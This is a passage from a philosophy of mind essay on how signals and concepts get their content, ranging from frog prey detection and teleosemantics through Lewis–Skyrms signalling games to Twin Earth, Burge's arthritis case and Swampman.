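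Ewert's group also recorded from neurons in the midbrains of freely moving toads. Some neurons fired rapidly just before the toad turned towards the wormlike stripe, but fired only once or twice when the stripe moved broadside on. After damage to a nearby region that normally inhibits these neurons, the toads treated every moving object as prey, including the broadside stripe. Ewert calls the neurons prey detectors because their firing reflects how well a shape fits the toad's category of prey. But the researchers defined this category by what toads turn towards, which includes black stripes.

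Real frogs also discriminate among prey more finely than the frogs in philosophers' examples. Valdez and Nishikawa (1997), in *Sensory modulation and behavioral choice during feeding in the Australian frog*, filmed five frogs catching termites, waxworms, crickets, earthworms and newborn mice. The frogs seized mice and earthworms with their jaws and caught the rest with their tongues. They tilted their heads up for mice and down for earthworms. A statistical analysis of the frogs' movements correctly identified the prey in 119 of 126 captures. The frogs seemed to choose a method mainly by sight, using the prey's size, shape and speed.

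A frog may therefore have several prey signals, and *small dark moving thing* is shorthand for something more precise. But the frogs could have been sorting their prey by appearance, so we can still ask whether each signal represents a kind of animal, a kind of food or a certain look.

### Which snaps are mistakes?

The rival contents give different verdicts on what the frog gets wrong:

| What the frog snaps at | If the signal means *fly* | If it means *food* | If it means *small dark moving thing* |
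|---|---|---|---|
| A fly | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| A cricket | Mistaken | Correct | Correct |
| A lead pellet | Mistaken | Mistaken | Correct |
| An experimenter's hand | Mistaken | Mistaken | Mistaken |

A frog can be wrong whether its signal means *fly*, *food* or *small dark moving thing*. Some philosophers thought that error was impossible on the last reading, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that frogs with certain brain injuries will try to catch an experimenter's hand, or even their own limbs.

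A toad that stops snapping at something isn't necessarily correcting a mistake, so the change may not tell us which of its snaps were errors. A toad that repeatedly sees the same wormlike dummy eventually stops responding to it, although it will still respond to a dummy of the same size with different markings. Ewert classifies this as habituation, which comes from repetition and doesn't depend on whether the toad gets fed. A toad might lose interest in a real worm behind glass in the same way.

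### Two arguments for indeterminacy

Fodor asked us to suppose that, where frogs evolved, all flies were small dark moving things and all small dark moving things were flies. Snapping at flies would then have helped frogs as much as snapping at small dark moving things, so we could describe the detector's function as finding flies or as finding small dark moving things. But if the signal's content depends on which description we choose, teleosemantics hasn't explained that content in naturalistic terms.

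The standard reply is that "selected for" is a causal notion, so two properties can always occur together while only one of them explains the selection. This is why the heart's function is to pump and not to thump, although it always does both. Similarly, suppose every fly near a certain pond hatched within a mile of it. The frogs' detector still wouldn't have the function of finding things that hatched within a mile, because a fly's birthplace made no difference to whether a frog saw it or what the frog gained by eating it.

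This answers Fodor's original argument. He later extended it to all explanations of traits as adaptations, which made it less of a special problem for teleosemantics.

Neander argued in 1995 that the causal reply still doesn't settle what the frog represents. Ancestral frogs survived because their detectors responded to small dark moving things *and* because those things were nutritious, so neither property was a side effect like the thumping of the heart. In Neander's example, selection favoured a change in the blood of some antelopes. The change let them take up more oxygen, so they could live on higher ground, where they found better pasture and became healthier. Each step helped to cause the selection, so asking which step was a cause doesn't single out one as the function. Unlike Fodor's argument, Neander's doesn't require the properties to occur together every time.

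Measuring how much a detector helps an animal doesn't settle what the detector represents either. In *Teleosemantics and Indeterminacy*, Martínez imagines a creature, Democritus, with a mechanism that switches on whenever something orange and round is near and makes Democritus eat it. Most of these things are peaches. Suppose the mechanism switches on 100 times, for 90 peaches that each add two points of fitness and ten orange balls that each subtract one. If we call it a peach detector, it has 90 hits, which add 180 points, and ten false alarms, which subtract ten. If we call it a detector of orange round things, it has 100 hits, which add 1.7 points each on average, and no false alarms. The total is 170 points on both descriptions.

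The two rats we compared, one pressing a bar for a light and the other for a tone, behaved differently and could earn different rewards. The frog's behaviour is the same under either description, so further selection could not favour one description over the other.

### Food, or the way food looks?

Millikan thinks the frog's signal is about food. The system that uses the signal has the function of feeding the frog, and in the past it did so only when there was food where the frog snapped. The food didn't have to be a fly, since a cricket would have done as well.

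An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out that the signal has other users, such as the system that turns the frog towards its prey. We could describe this system's function as turning the frog towards food or towards small dark moving things, so the problem seems to return. Millikan can reply that we should ask when turning helped earlier frogs, and it helped when there was food.

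Neander thinks the signal represents something small, dark and moving. A frog's visual system responds in the same way to two things that look alike, even if only one is nutritious, so it can't have the function of responding to nutrition. Neander's view fits the experiments well, since Lettvin and colleagues and Ewert explained their findings by the size, shape and movement of objects. Neander and Schulte add that, in mainstream theories of vision, an animal represents a thing's surface before deeper properties such as food value. Millikan's theory seems to leave out the earlier stage.

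I find Neander's argument stronger for nerve fibres near the eye than for whatever finally triggers the tongue strike. An animal could represent shape at one stage of processing and food at another, and the philosophers' example leaves the stage unspecified.

Nicholas Agar would combine the candidates. If being small, dark, moving and nutritious all helped cause the selection, the signal is about small, dark, moving food. Carolyn Price, whose theory is otherwise close to Millikan's, holds instead that every trait has a single correct function, and offers several principles for finding it. Berent Enç agreed that teleosemantics needs functions to be determinate in this way, but doubted that Price had shown they are.

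In *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, Artiga objects that Agar's strategy makes contents determinate but implausible. If we include every property that helped, a dragonfly chasing its prey represents a black, nutritious, unpoisoned, fitness-enhancing mosquito. Determinacy alone is easy to achieve. Neander observed that a theory on which every mental state meant that today is Tuesday would have no problem with indeterminacy.

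### Uninfected food with no crow nearby

Even real food doesn't always help a frog, because the fly may carry a disease or a crow may be waiting to eat the frog. Snapping helped ancestral frogs only when nothing like this went wrong. On Millikan's theory, the signal might therefore mean *food that isn't infected, with no crow nearby*, and we could keep adding conditions.

Neander's theory avoids this result, because frogs' eyes have never responded to the absence of an infection. Millikan replies similarly that the visual system cannot have the function of producing signals with such specific content, because nothing that reaches the eye carries information about infections or crows.

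What reaches the frog's eye doesn't guarantee food either, but only makes it likely. Suppose that 80 of every 100 small dark moving things near a pond are food, and that 78 are uninfected food with no crow nearby. Seeing one is then good evidence for both. Millikan needs a kind of information that the frog has about food but not about uninfected food, and it is hard to see what that could be. Martínez also concludes that Millikan's reply fails to make the content determinate.

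### Why do the properties go together?

In *A Naturalistic Account of Content and an Application to Modal Epistemology*, Martínez (2010) argues that both approaches start from the wrong place. Starting with what is useful to an animal leads to contents like *fertile mate that will not die before reproducing*, while starting with what the animal can detect leads to patterns on the retina. Martínez uses the whole list of properties to work out the content instead of choosing one.

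Democritus's mechanism stayed useful for generations because orange round things went on being nutritious, and they did so because peach trees produce fruit with all three properties. Philosophers of science call a group of properties that some mechanism keeps together a *homeostatic property cluster*. Martínez says that Democritus's state is about the cluster, that is, about peaches. By the same reasoning, the frog's signal is about flies, if flies are what its ancestors ate. Crows aren't part of what the signal is about, because nothing about flies keeps crows away.

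This seems an improvement, because it gives an ordinary content and a reason for choosing it. It works less well for an animal with a mixed diet. The frogs that Valdez and Nishikawa filmed ate insects, worms and mice, and the narrowest kind that includes all of these may be *animal*. The difficulty would shrink if the frogs had a separate signal for each kind of prey, but the films don't show whether they did.

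Artiga combines this idea with Millikan's theory. A dragonfly has neurons that fire only when a target of the right size moves in the right direction, and when they fire, it flies to intercept the target. Artiga accepts that Millikan's theory rules out patterns of light on the eye as what the neurons represent, but thinks it doesn't determine which of the mosquito's properties they represent, since many of those properties helped. To settle that, Artiga also considers what explains why the properties occur together. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Artiga extends the approach to representations of things that aren't natural kinds, which might help with mixed diets.

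### The kimu and the red flag

Paul Pietroski made the choice between Millikan and Neander starker with a story published in 1992. Creatures called kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state, B, that occurs when they see red. They enjoy this state, so each morning they climb the nearest hill to see the rising sun or some red flowers. Predators called snorf hunt in the valley at that time, so the climbers escape them, and the mutation spreads for this reason alone. Today's kimu may never have seen a snorf and might not recognise one.

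On Millikan's theory, B means something like *fewer snorf this way*, because B helped the kimu only when it led them away from snorf. On this theory, nothing in a kimu's brain represents red. On Neander's theory, B means *red*, because red things cause it and the absence of snorf does not. On Agar's approach, B would presumably mean *red place without snorf*.

Pietroski suggested a test in which we plant a red flag in a crowd of snorf. The kimu would eagerly join the crowd, which suggests that they want to see red and know nothing about snorf. But Millikan can predict this behaviour too. On her theory the kimu are fatally wrong about where the snorf are, while on Neander's they are right about the colour of the flag. The test therefore shows what causes B but not what B is about, much as the pigeon's pecks at a new cubist painting did not show whether it was right to peck.

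We might also learn more about what the kimu want by checking whether they settle down once they reach the flag, and whether the survivors of an attack still seek out red things. If they do, it would be natural to say that they want to see red, though a defender of Millikan could still say that they never learn from their mistakes about snorf.

Millikan accepts that B is about snorf, and again denies that a state must be about what causes it. Otherwise a tortoise couldn't think that there was food ahead, since nobody can see that a thing is nutritious. Price adds that avoiding snorf is a better reason to climb a hill than seeing red. But people climb hills to watch the sunrise, which seems reason enough. Price's reading also makes it harder to understand why the kimu hurry towards the flag, unless we add that they can't represent snorf correctly when something red is nearby.

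Neander's answer seems better here. The snorf explain why there are kimu with state B today, but red explains where a particular kimu goes in the morning. This doesn't settle what the frog represents, because the kimu enjoy seeing red whether or not it keeps them safe, while a frog that catches a pellet gains nothing.

### Hearts and kidneys, angles and sides

A small dark moving thing could be something other than a fly, even if every one near Fodor's frogs was a fly. But Fodor argued that some properties can't occur separately, so selection could never favor one over the other. One of his examples was having a heart and having a kidney, which he assumed the laws of nature keep together. Another was having three angles and having three sides.

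The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that we should ask whether the two properties have different effects, as hearts and kidneys clearly do. If a predator found its prey by listening for a heartbeat, selection could favour it for responding to hearts and not to kidneys, even if everything it ever caught had both.

Having three angles and having three sides are harder to separate. If they have all the same effects, they may be a single property, though a thinker could still have two concepts of it, TRIANGULAR and TRILATERAL. Or these concepts may be complex, with ANGLE as part of one and SIDE as part of the other. The frog's eye shows that this is at least possible, because the fibres in the experiment responded to the corner of a square and not to its side. Every square has both corners and sides, but the two can affect an animal differently, so selection could favour a separate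 response to each.

This doesn't help with *cow, in a world where seven is a prime number*, since the part about seven has no effects. The better answer here seems to be that the part about seven adds no further property, so there is nothing for the farmer's concept to be about instead of cows.

### Does the frog's signal need a single content?

Some defenders of teleosemantics think we should stop looking for the one correct answer. Daniel Dennett sees no problem if the frog's signal has no determinate content. Papineau used to say the same about any creature without separate beliefs and desires, but had abandoned this view by 2016. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Karl Bergman argued in 2021 that the frog's indeterminacy is mild, more like vagueness than a complete failure to mean anything in particular. He also thinks there are good reasons to think it doesn't extend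 to human beliefs and desires. Mild indeterminacy would also explain why philosophers still disagree about the frog.

Shea holds that contents need only be as determinate as our explanations require, so an indeterminate answer may be good enough here. We mention food to explain why a frog that swallows pellets goes hungry, and shape and movement to explain why Ewert's toads turned towards one stripe and not the other, and we can accept both explanations.

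Artiga is more troubled by this indeterminacy, because our brains also contain many unconscious states that do fairly simple jobs, and our best theories in cognitive science seem to give them definite contents. If the frog's signal has no definite content, many of these states may not have any either. We could perhaps accept that in early vision, but not in the farmer's beliefs about cows. Someone who accepts indeterminacy in frogs therefore has to explain what makes the content of those beliefs definite.

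## Can signals acquire meaning through reinforcement alone?

We can't observe the history that gave the frog its signal, so people can easily disagree about what selection favoured. In a signalling game, we can follow a signal from its first use and record every reward. David Lewis introduced these games in *Convention* (1969). *Communication and Representation Understood as Sender-Receiver Coordination* (Planer and Godfrey-Smith, 2020) explains that Lewis wanted to defend the idea of conventions of meaning, which Quine had attacked. He started with simple cases such as Paul Revere's lantern code, one if by land and two if by sea.

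In the basic game, a sender sees the state of the world and sends a signal. A receiver sees only the signal and chooses an act. Both get the same reward if the act suits the state, and nothing otherwise. Suppose a child on a hill can see whether a cow or a horse has got out, and can whistle or clap. A second child waits in the barn and brings either a cow halter or a horse halter. Each child gets an apple if the halter fits. They could use a whistle for cows and a clap for horses, or the reverse, and either code would earn them both an apple every time. Lewis called a perfect code of this kind a signalling system.

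Lewis assumed that the players were rational and knew a lot about each other, so their thoughts already had content. Brian Skyrms replaced rational choice with natural selection or simple learning. The sender and receiver can then be parts of one animal, rather like Millikan's producers and consumers. Birch, in *Propositional content in signalling systems*, suggests that we might explain mental representation as a form of internalised signalling. In a signalling game, learning has to settle both when a signal occurs and what it leads to, whereas in Dretske's example the rat's brain state already responded to the light and learning only had to connect it to the paws.

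### Balls in urns

Suppose the child on the hill has two urns, one for cows and one for horses. Each contains one ball marked *whistle* and one marked *clap*. The child in the barn has an urn for whistles and an urn for claps, each containing a *cow halter* ball and a *horse halter* ball. On each round, each child draws a ball at random from the relevant urn, follows its label and puts it back. If the halter fits, each child adds another ball of the same kind to that urn. If it doesn't, they change nothing. The urns stand for the children's tendencies, so the children needn't understand the game.

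The first three rounds might go like this:

1. A horse gets out. The first child whistles, and the second brings the horse halter. The horse urn now has two *whistle* balls and one *clap*, and the whistle urn has two *horse halter* balls and one *cow halter*.
2. A cow gets out. The first child whistles, and the second brings the horse halter, which was twice as likely as the cow halter. Nobody gets an apple, and the urns stay the same.
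3. Another cow gets out. The first child claps, and the second happens to bring the cow halter. The cow urn now has two *clap* balls and one *whistle*, and the clap urn has two *cow halter* balls and one *horse halter*.

If a horse gets out next, the children can succeed with a whistle (2/3 × 2/3) or, by luck, with a clap (1/3 × 1/3). Their chance of success is therefore 5/9, up from 1/2 at the start, and it is the same if a cow gets out.

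In *Learning to signal*, Argiento, Pemantle and colleagues proved that if the two states are equally likely, the proportion of successful rounds approaches 1 with probability 1. Each code is equally likely to emerge. The children might have been expected to get stuck in what game theorists call babbling, where the sender signals at random and the receiver ignores the signals, because neither child could then do better by changing alone.

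The proof shows that babbling is unstable. It uses the number of *whistle* balls in the horse urn times the number of *clap* balls in the cow urn, minus the product of the other two numbers. This quantity is zero if the signals are unrelated to the animals, and after our three rounds it is 2 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 3. When each number is expressed as a share of all the sender's balls, any difference from zero grows on average. A few lucky draws can therefore start a code, which the rewards then strengthen.

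### Where learning gets stuck

The guarantee fails when there are more states. Barrett (2006), in *Numerical Simulations of the Lewis Signaling Game*, ran games of a million rounds with equal numbers of states, signals and acts. He counted a game as a failure if fewer than 80% of its rounds succeeded. The failure rate was 9.6% with three states, 21.9% with four and 59.4% with eight.

In one failed run with three states, the sender used two signals for state A and a single signal for both B and C. When the receiver got the shared signal, it did the act for B 62% of the time and the act for C 38% of the time. The players therefore always succeeded in A and averaged 50% success across B and C, which gives an overall success rate of two thirds. They could have done better by using one of A's two signals only for C. But by the end of the run, the chance that the sender would use that signal in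 C and the receiver would then do the right act was about one in 19 billion.

Codes in which states share a signal are called *pooling* codes, and they become more common when some states are likelier than others. Barrett ran 100 games of a million rounds for each of these combinations:

| Probabilities of the three states | Runs that approached a perfect code |
|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 92% |
| 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 | 69% |
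| 0.25, 0.25, 0.5 | 42% |
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 12% |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 0% |

Similar problems arise when signals evolve by natural selection instead of being learned. If 90% of the animals that get out are cows, a receiver who always brings the cow halter succeeds 90% of the time. In a population where senders signal at random, a newcomer who acts on the signals succeeds only half the time. Skyrms wrote in 1996 that "the emergence of meaning is a moral certainty", but he says "I was wrong" after quoting this claim in *Evolution in Lewis Signaling Games*.

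Punishment can help. When Barrett's players also removed a ball after each failure, 99.2% of runs with four states succeeded, compared with 78.1% without punishment. Removing two balls made learning slightly less reliable than removing none. With eight states, even removing one ball per failure was too harsh, and the players did better if they also added two balls per success. Bruner, O'Connor and colleagues (2015) found in *David Lewis in the Lab* that small groups of people can also develop codes quickly, though they too do worse with more than two states or with unequal probabilities.

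Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès proved in *Reinforcement learning in signaling game* (2011) that, for any number of states and signals, the expected reward rises on average and eventually settles. It may settle below the maximum, because learning can end in a code with two signals for one state or one signal for two states. So reinforcement can create a useful code where there was none, but not always the best one.

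### Measuring what a signal carries

Skyrms measures a signal's informational content by how much it changes the probability of each state. For each state, we divide its probability given the signal by its probability beforehand, and take the logarithm to base 2:

log₂(P(state given signal) / P(state))

For Skyrms, a signal's content is a list of numbers, one for each state, and each number is the base-2 logarithm of the factor by which the signal changes that state's probability. If an eagle, a leopard, a snake and no predator are equally likely, a perfect leopard call raises the probability of a leopard from 1/4 to 1, so the number for leopards is log₂ 4 = 2. The other three states fall to probability zero, so their numbers are written as minus infinity. If monkeys use one call for both leopards and snakes, each of those states goes from 1/4 to 1/2 and gets the number log₂ 2 = 1. The shared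 call still rules out eagles and the absence of predators.

We can also watch content develop. At the start of the children's game, a whistle's number is 0 for both animals. After our three rounds, a whistle makes a horse 2/3 likely, so the numbers are about 0.42 for a horse and −0.58 for a cow. If the children settle on this code, the number for a horse will approach 1. Isaac (2018) treats such a list as capturing a signal's complete significance. But the list depends only on when the sender sends the signal, so it would be the same even if the receiver always brought the wrong halter.

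### One halter for two kinds of cow

Now suppose that brown cows, black cows and horses get out equally often, and that the child on the hill can whistle, shout or clap. The cow halter fits both kinds of cow. Over 900 rounds, the children can earn 900 apples each by whistling for all cows and clapping for horses. They can also earn 900 each by whistling for brown cows, shouting for black ones and clapping for horses, as long as both whistling and shouting bring the cow halter. The children therefore have no incentive to prefer one signaling system over the other.

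If a code does separate brown cows from black ones, it will be because of chance draws early in the game. Yet Skyrms's measure gives the whistle different contents in the two codes. If the child whistles only for brown cows, brown cows get log₂ 3, or about 1.58. If the child whistles for both, each kind of cow gets about 0.58. The child on the remote farm had never met a black cow, but here black cows appear hundreds of times, and the rewards still don't determine whether the whistle means *cow* or *brown cow*.

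When there are fewer signals than states, rewards can favour a grouping, though not always one we would find natural. *Signals* (Skyrms 2008) gives an example with three states but only two signals and two acts, which we can adapt by adding donkeys. Suppose the cow halter fits a donkey badly and earns 0.6 of an apple, while the horse halter fits worse and earns 0.4. If the three animals are equally common, using one signal for cows and donkeys and another for horses can earn an average of 0.87 apples per round, while grouping donkeys with horses earns at most 0.8. The best code therefore groups donkeys with cows, although donkeys are much more like horses.

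Barrett found something similar in a game with four states and two senders, each of whom had only two signals. Neither sender's signal could identify the state alone, but in about three quarters of runs the players learned a code in which the two signals together did. If the states were cows, horses, sheep and goats, one sender's whistle might mean *cow or goat*, and the other's might mean *cow or sheep*. Barrett concludes that such groupings track "arbitrary, but pragmatically useful distinctions", though they may look like natural kinds.

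### Can a whistle be false?

Suppose the children have settled on whistling for cows, but the child on the hill can't tell a horse from a cow at dusk. Of 1,000 animals that get out, 490 are cows, 10 are horses at dusk and 500 are horses in daylight.

| Animal | Probability beforehand | Probability given a whistle | Skyrms's measure | Apples for bringing the cow halter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow | 0.49 | 0.98 | 1 | 1 |
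| Horse at dusk | 0.01 | 0.02 | 1 | 0 |
| Horse in daylight | 0.50 | 0 | −∞ | 0 |

The whistle doubles the probability of each of two states, a cow and a horse at dusk, so Skyrms's measure gives them the same number. Skyrms says that a signal has propositional content, which can be true or false, if it rules out at least one state. The content is that one of the remaining states obtains. The whistle therefore means *cow or horse at dusk*, and the disjunction problem returns.

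Birch shows that the difficulty is general, because no signal can ever be false on Skyrms's account. For a signal to be false in some state, its content must rule out that state, so the probability of the state given the signal must be zero. But the sender must have sent the signal in that state at least once, so the probability can't be zero.

We might relax the account by ignoring any state that the signal makes less than 5% likely. The whistle would then mean *cow*. Dretske had already objected that this kind of repair fails for combinations of claims. A whistle might make it 96% likely that the animal is a cow and 96% likely that it is in the top field, but only 92% likely that both are true. The whistle would then carry each piece of information but not both together.

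Skyrms allows for *misinformation*, which a signal contains if it raises the probability of a state that doesn't obtain or lowers the probability of the one that does. But by this definition even a whistle for a real cow contains misinformation, because it doubles the probability of a horse at dusk. Godfrey-Smith (2012), in *Review of Brian Skyrms' Signals*, objects to a similar result. In one of Skyrms's examples, a sender benefits by using one signal for two states that the receiver would prefer to tell apart, and Skyrms calls this deception. Godfrey-Smith replies that the signal means only that one of the two states obtains, which is true, so the sender has withheld information but hasn't lied.

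### The nearest perfect code

Birch's own solution is to determine a signal's content from the information it *would* carry in the nearest stable situation where each state has its own signal. He applies this to a game in which a needy animal always signals for help and a healthy one sometimes does. In the nearest such situation, only needy animals would signal. The signal therefore means that the sender is needy, and it is false when a healthy animal sends it.

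Birch designed this proposal for evolving populations, but we can apply it to the children. After their first round, the nearest perfect code was the one in which a whistle means *horse*, so the whistle for a cow in the second round would already count as false. That seems too early to call the whistle a mistake, since the children could still have ended up with the opposite code.

The proposal also has trouble when there are more states than signals. Birch imagines 100 states and 99 signals, where 98 signals each indicate one state and the last covers the remaining two. There is no single nearest perfect code, because a new signal could go to either of those two states. Yet it would be odd to conclude that none of the 99 signals has propositional content.

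### The whistles that keep the code going

Godfrey-Smith suggests asking which uses of a signal help to maintain it. A male vervet monkey may give a false alarm call to keep a rival away, but this works only because other calls warn of real predators. If false alarms became too common, monkeys would stop responding. Similarly, the children keep using their code because they get apples for whistles for cows, not for whistles for horses at dusk.

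*Content in Simple Signalling Systems* (Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao, 2017) turns this idea into a measure of *functional content*. The measure applies only once selection or learning has brought the signals to an equilibrium, where neither player can do better by changing alone. The baseline is what each player would earn if the receiver ignored all signals and always chose the single best act. A state is part of a signal's functional content if the sender sometimes sends the signal in that state and both players then earn more than the baseline.

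The children could earn a baseline of 0.51 apples per round by always bringing the horse halter. After a whistle, they earn 1 apple if the animal is a cow and 0 if it is a horse at dusk. The functional content of the whistle is therefore just *cow*, and whistling for a horse at dusk is a mistake.

The measure also covers deliberate exploitation. In an example from Shea and colleagues, a female gets 2 points for mating with a high-quality male, 0 for mating with a low-quality male and 1 for refusing. High-quality males always send a costly signal, and low-quality males sometimes do. At equilibrium, half of the males who send the signal are high-quality, and females accept a signalling male half the time. A female then averages 1.5 points with high-quality senders and 0.5 with low-quality ones, compared with a baseline of 1. The signal's functional content is *high-quality male*, even though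 a male who sends it is equally likely to be of either quality. The signal is false when a low-quality male sends it, and if the female accepts him, he has deceived her.

I think this improves on Skyrms's measure, because it explains how a signal can be false without appealing to what anyone intends. But it counts a signal as false only when something goes wrong with the rewards. Suppose the children use a whistle for brown cows and a different signal for black ones, and the first child once whistles by accident when the cow is black. The second child brings the cow halter, it fits, and both get an apple. On this measure, black cows have become a small part of what the whistle means, so the whistle was true.

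### Who decides what the states are?

The verdict on the horse at dusk depended on our treating the horse and the cow as separate states. We could instead have listed *animal that looks like a cow* as a single state, with a probability of 0.5. The child whistles in exactly that state, and the cow halter yields an average of 0.98 apples in it, well above the baseline. The whistle's functional content would then be *animal that looks like a cow*, and the whistle would be true at dusk.

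Whether a signal counts as a mistake can depend on how we divide the world into states, which Birch calls the partition problem. Vervets sometimes give their leopard call when they see a cheetah. This looks like a mistake if we count leopards and cheetahs as different states, but not if we count them both as large cats. Shea and colleagues have a related problem, because they would sometimes like to merge two states into one but have no rule for doing so that wouldn't also turn every pooling code into a perfect one.

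Birch mentions, but doesn't adopt, the option of counting two states as one if they yield the same rewards in all circumstances. This would separate cows from horses at dusk, since different halters fit them, and it would merge brown cows with black ones. Birch worries that rewards in nature depend on very fine differences, so we might end up with far too many states. The mechanical cow raises the opposite problem. If the cow halter fits it and the children get their apples, it belongs to the same state as real cows, and whistling for it is not a mistake.

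## Can two thinkers respond alike and still have different concepts?

The children's rewards couldn't distinguish a mechanical cow from a real one. Putnam's Twin Earth also involves two things that look alike, but a different thinker encounters each one. The two thinkers respond alike and earn the same rewards, yet they seem to have different concepts.

### Water in 1750

Putnam (1975), in *The meaning of 'meaning'*, imagines Twin Earth, a planet almost exactly like ours except that the liquid in its lakes and rain isn't H2O. The liquid has a long chemical formula, which he shortens to XYZ. It tastes like water and quenches thirst, and people there call it "water". In 1750, nobody on either planet could have told the two liquids apart. Putnam imagines a man of that time called Oscar, and a double on Twin Earth with the same feelings and inner speech. Putnam argues that Oscar's word "water"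 was nevertheless true only of H2O, and the double's only of XYZ.

When Oscar points at a glass and says "this is water", he means that anything else is water if it is the same liquid as the one in the glass. His explanation fails if the glass contains gin, because the liquid has to be the same as most of what people around him call water. Finding out whether two samples are the same liquid may take a great deal of science. If somebody had shown Oscar some XYZ, he would have called it water and been wrong. A chemist who refused to call XYZ water a century later would have known more than Oscar but meant the same thing by "water".

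The simplest form of dispositionalism can't give this result. Both men would apply WATER to either liquid, so both concepts would be about *H2O or XYZ*. A dispositionalist could accept this and say that water is anything drinkable and odourless that we can swim and sail in. But then the later chemist would have changed the meaning of the word instead of discovering something about water.

A better view is that a word applies to whatever we would apply it to with full information. If Oscar learned enough chemistry, he would stop applying "water" to XYZ, and his double would stop applying it to H2O. They share a disposition to apply the word to whatever has the same chemistry as their local samples, but they would apply it to different liquids because their lakes contain different liquids.

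Rewards don't distinguish the two men either, since each could have quenched his thirst 10,000 times. Dretske's theory can still distinguish them, because learning connected Oscar's brain state to drinking when it indicated H2O, and his double's when it indicated XYZ. A teleosemanticist can similarly point out that their ancestors drank different liquids. But both liquids helped by quenching thirst, so we could also say that both concepts are about drinkable liquid, just as the frog's signal might be about food. To get Putnam's answer, we need a reason to say that each concept is about a particular substance instead. Martínez's theory offers one, since being H2O explains why the useful properties of Earth's water go together.

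Theories that rely on actual causes still need a rule for which causes count. Suppose Oscar wakes up on Twin Earth and drinks from a lake of XYZ. Lalor (1998), in *Swampman, Etiology, and Content*, holds that a traveller's thoughts would still be about H2O, so Oscar's first thought about the lake is mistaken. Rupert's test seems to give a different result. If H2O has caused WATER in 950 of Oscar's 1,000 encounters with it, and XYZ has done so in one out of one, XYZ has the higher proportion, so one sip would have changed what the concept is about. Rupert could require more encounters, but because Oscar can't tell the liquids apart, the two proportions would probably end up about equal however long he stayed.

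### Arthritis in the thigh

Burge (1979), in *Individualism and the mental*, describes a patient who has had arthritis for years and knows a fair amount about it. He comes to believe it has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him this is impossible, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints, and the patient accepts the correction.

Burge then asks us to imagine that the patient has the same body and physical history, and has heard the same words, but lives in a community where "arthritis" also covers other rheumatoid ailments. In that community, the patient's word "arthritis" doesn't mean arthritis, and Burge concludes that he has no thoughts about arthritis. Burge specifies that, before the visit to the doctor, nothing had reinforced or extinguished the patient's habit of applying the word to his thigh. So the patient's responses, ailments and rewards are the same in both cases,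 and we can suppose that his ancestors are too. Only other people's use of the word differs. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in the Philosophy of Mind and Language* uses the term "social externalism" for the view that such differences affect our thoughts.

Deference explains this case, as it did the case of the person who mixes up elms and beeches. The patient would defer to a doctor in either community, and the doctors would tell him different things. The theory that content depends on which applications *would* earn a reward also implies Burge's result, since one doctor would correct the patient and the other would agree. But it also implied that the two children whose parents disagreed about black cows had different concepts. If that was a mistake, we need a reason to treat doctors differently from parents. One possible reason is that the patient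 borrows his word from a public practice, whereas a parent's private assumption about cows is not part of any practice.

Davidson accepted Putnam's conclusion about water but rejected Burge's about arthritis. In *Knowing One's Own Mind* (1987), he recalls once believing that arthritis had to come from calcium deposits. Suppose that, while he still believed this, he and a better-informed friend both said that Carl had arthritis. We would normally report that they believed the same thing. But if we were talking to a doctor diagnosing Carl by telephone, we would add that Davidson thought arthritis must involve calcium. Davidson concludes that the simple report wasn't quite right. Burge could reply that it was true but misleading.

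If the patient had his own concept that applied to the ailment in his thigh, we would expect him to tell the doctor that the two of them were using the word differently. Instead he admits that he was wrong. This favours Burge's view, though people also defer to doctors out of politeness, or because they care more about the treatment than the word.

### What the twins share

Putnam calls a mental state *narrow* if being in it doesn't require anything outside the thinker to exist. Being jealous of somebody is not narrow, because that person has to exist. Defenders of narrow content say that Oscar and his double share such content. Both go to the well when they are thirsty, and it would be odd if psychologists had to explain this differently on the two planets. Fodor once argued that psychology should deal only with states that don't depend on the outside world. John Searle went further and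 held that ordinary meanings are already in the head.

It is hard to say what narrow content is about. Fodor's *Psychosemantics* treats it as a rule that assigns an ordinary content to each environment. The rule for WATER gives H2O on Earth and XYZ on Twin Earth. Dispositions might well fix such a rule, but the rule doesn't make any thought true or false until we specify the environment. It can explain why Oscar goes to the well, but not why the trip succeeds, because that depends on what is in the well.

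Another motive for narrow content is that we seem to know what we are thinking without studying chemistry. Davidson replies that whatever makes Oscar's thought be about H2O also makes his report of it be about H2O, so when he says "I think this is water", he is right. Davidson also argues that thoughts can be in the head even if we classify them by things outside it. Similarly, sunburn is a condition of the skin, even though an identical burn from another source wouldn't be sunburn.

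### A man from the swamp

Oscar and his double differ in their surroundings and their pasts. Davidson imagined a creature that has our surroundings but no past. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while Davidson is standing nearby. It destroys Davidson and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical copy of him. Swampman, as Davidson calls the copy, walks home and seems to greet Davidson's friends and write philosophy articles, and no one can tell it from Davidson.

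Davidson says that Swampman can't *recognise* the friends, having never met them, and doesn't mean anything by "house", having never learned the word. On teleosemantic theories, Swampman also has no thoughts at first, because selection hasn't favoured any of his states for anything. He has none on Dretske's theory either, because he hasn't learned anything, or on Rupert's, because he has no past encounters to count. Fodor's laws may hold for Swampman, but Fodor's added condition requires that a cow has caused his concept COW, and none has.

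Theories that base content on present dispositions imply the opposite, that Swampman's thoughts have as much content as Davidson's did. He would answer 125 to 68 + 57, and his beliefs would lead to actions that satisfied his desires, which these theories count as enough for content.

Twin Earth limits how much content Swampman's dispositions can give him. Lalor imagines Swampman appearing on a spaceship halfway between Earth and Twin Earth. Nothing about him makes his WATER a concept of Earth's liquid rather than Twin Earth's. Joe Levine suggested that it might be about watery stuff in general, though Lalor doubts that Swampman could think even about that without a connection to some actual liquid. A dispositionalist could therefore say that Swampman can think about shapes and perhaps sums, but not yet about water or Davidson's friends. Many people who find it absurd to say that Swampman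 has no thoughts might accept this.

### The car that nobody made

Dretske defended the historical view with an example about a car. Suppose a car like his Toyota Tercel came together by accident, with a pointer where the fuel gauge would be. The pointer doesn't respond to the fuel in the tank, but it isn't broken, because nobody made it to measure fuel.

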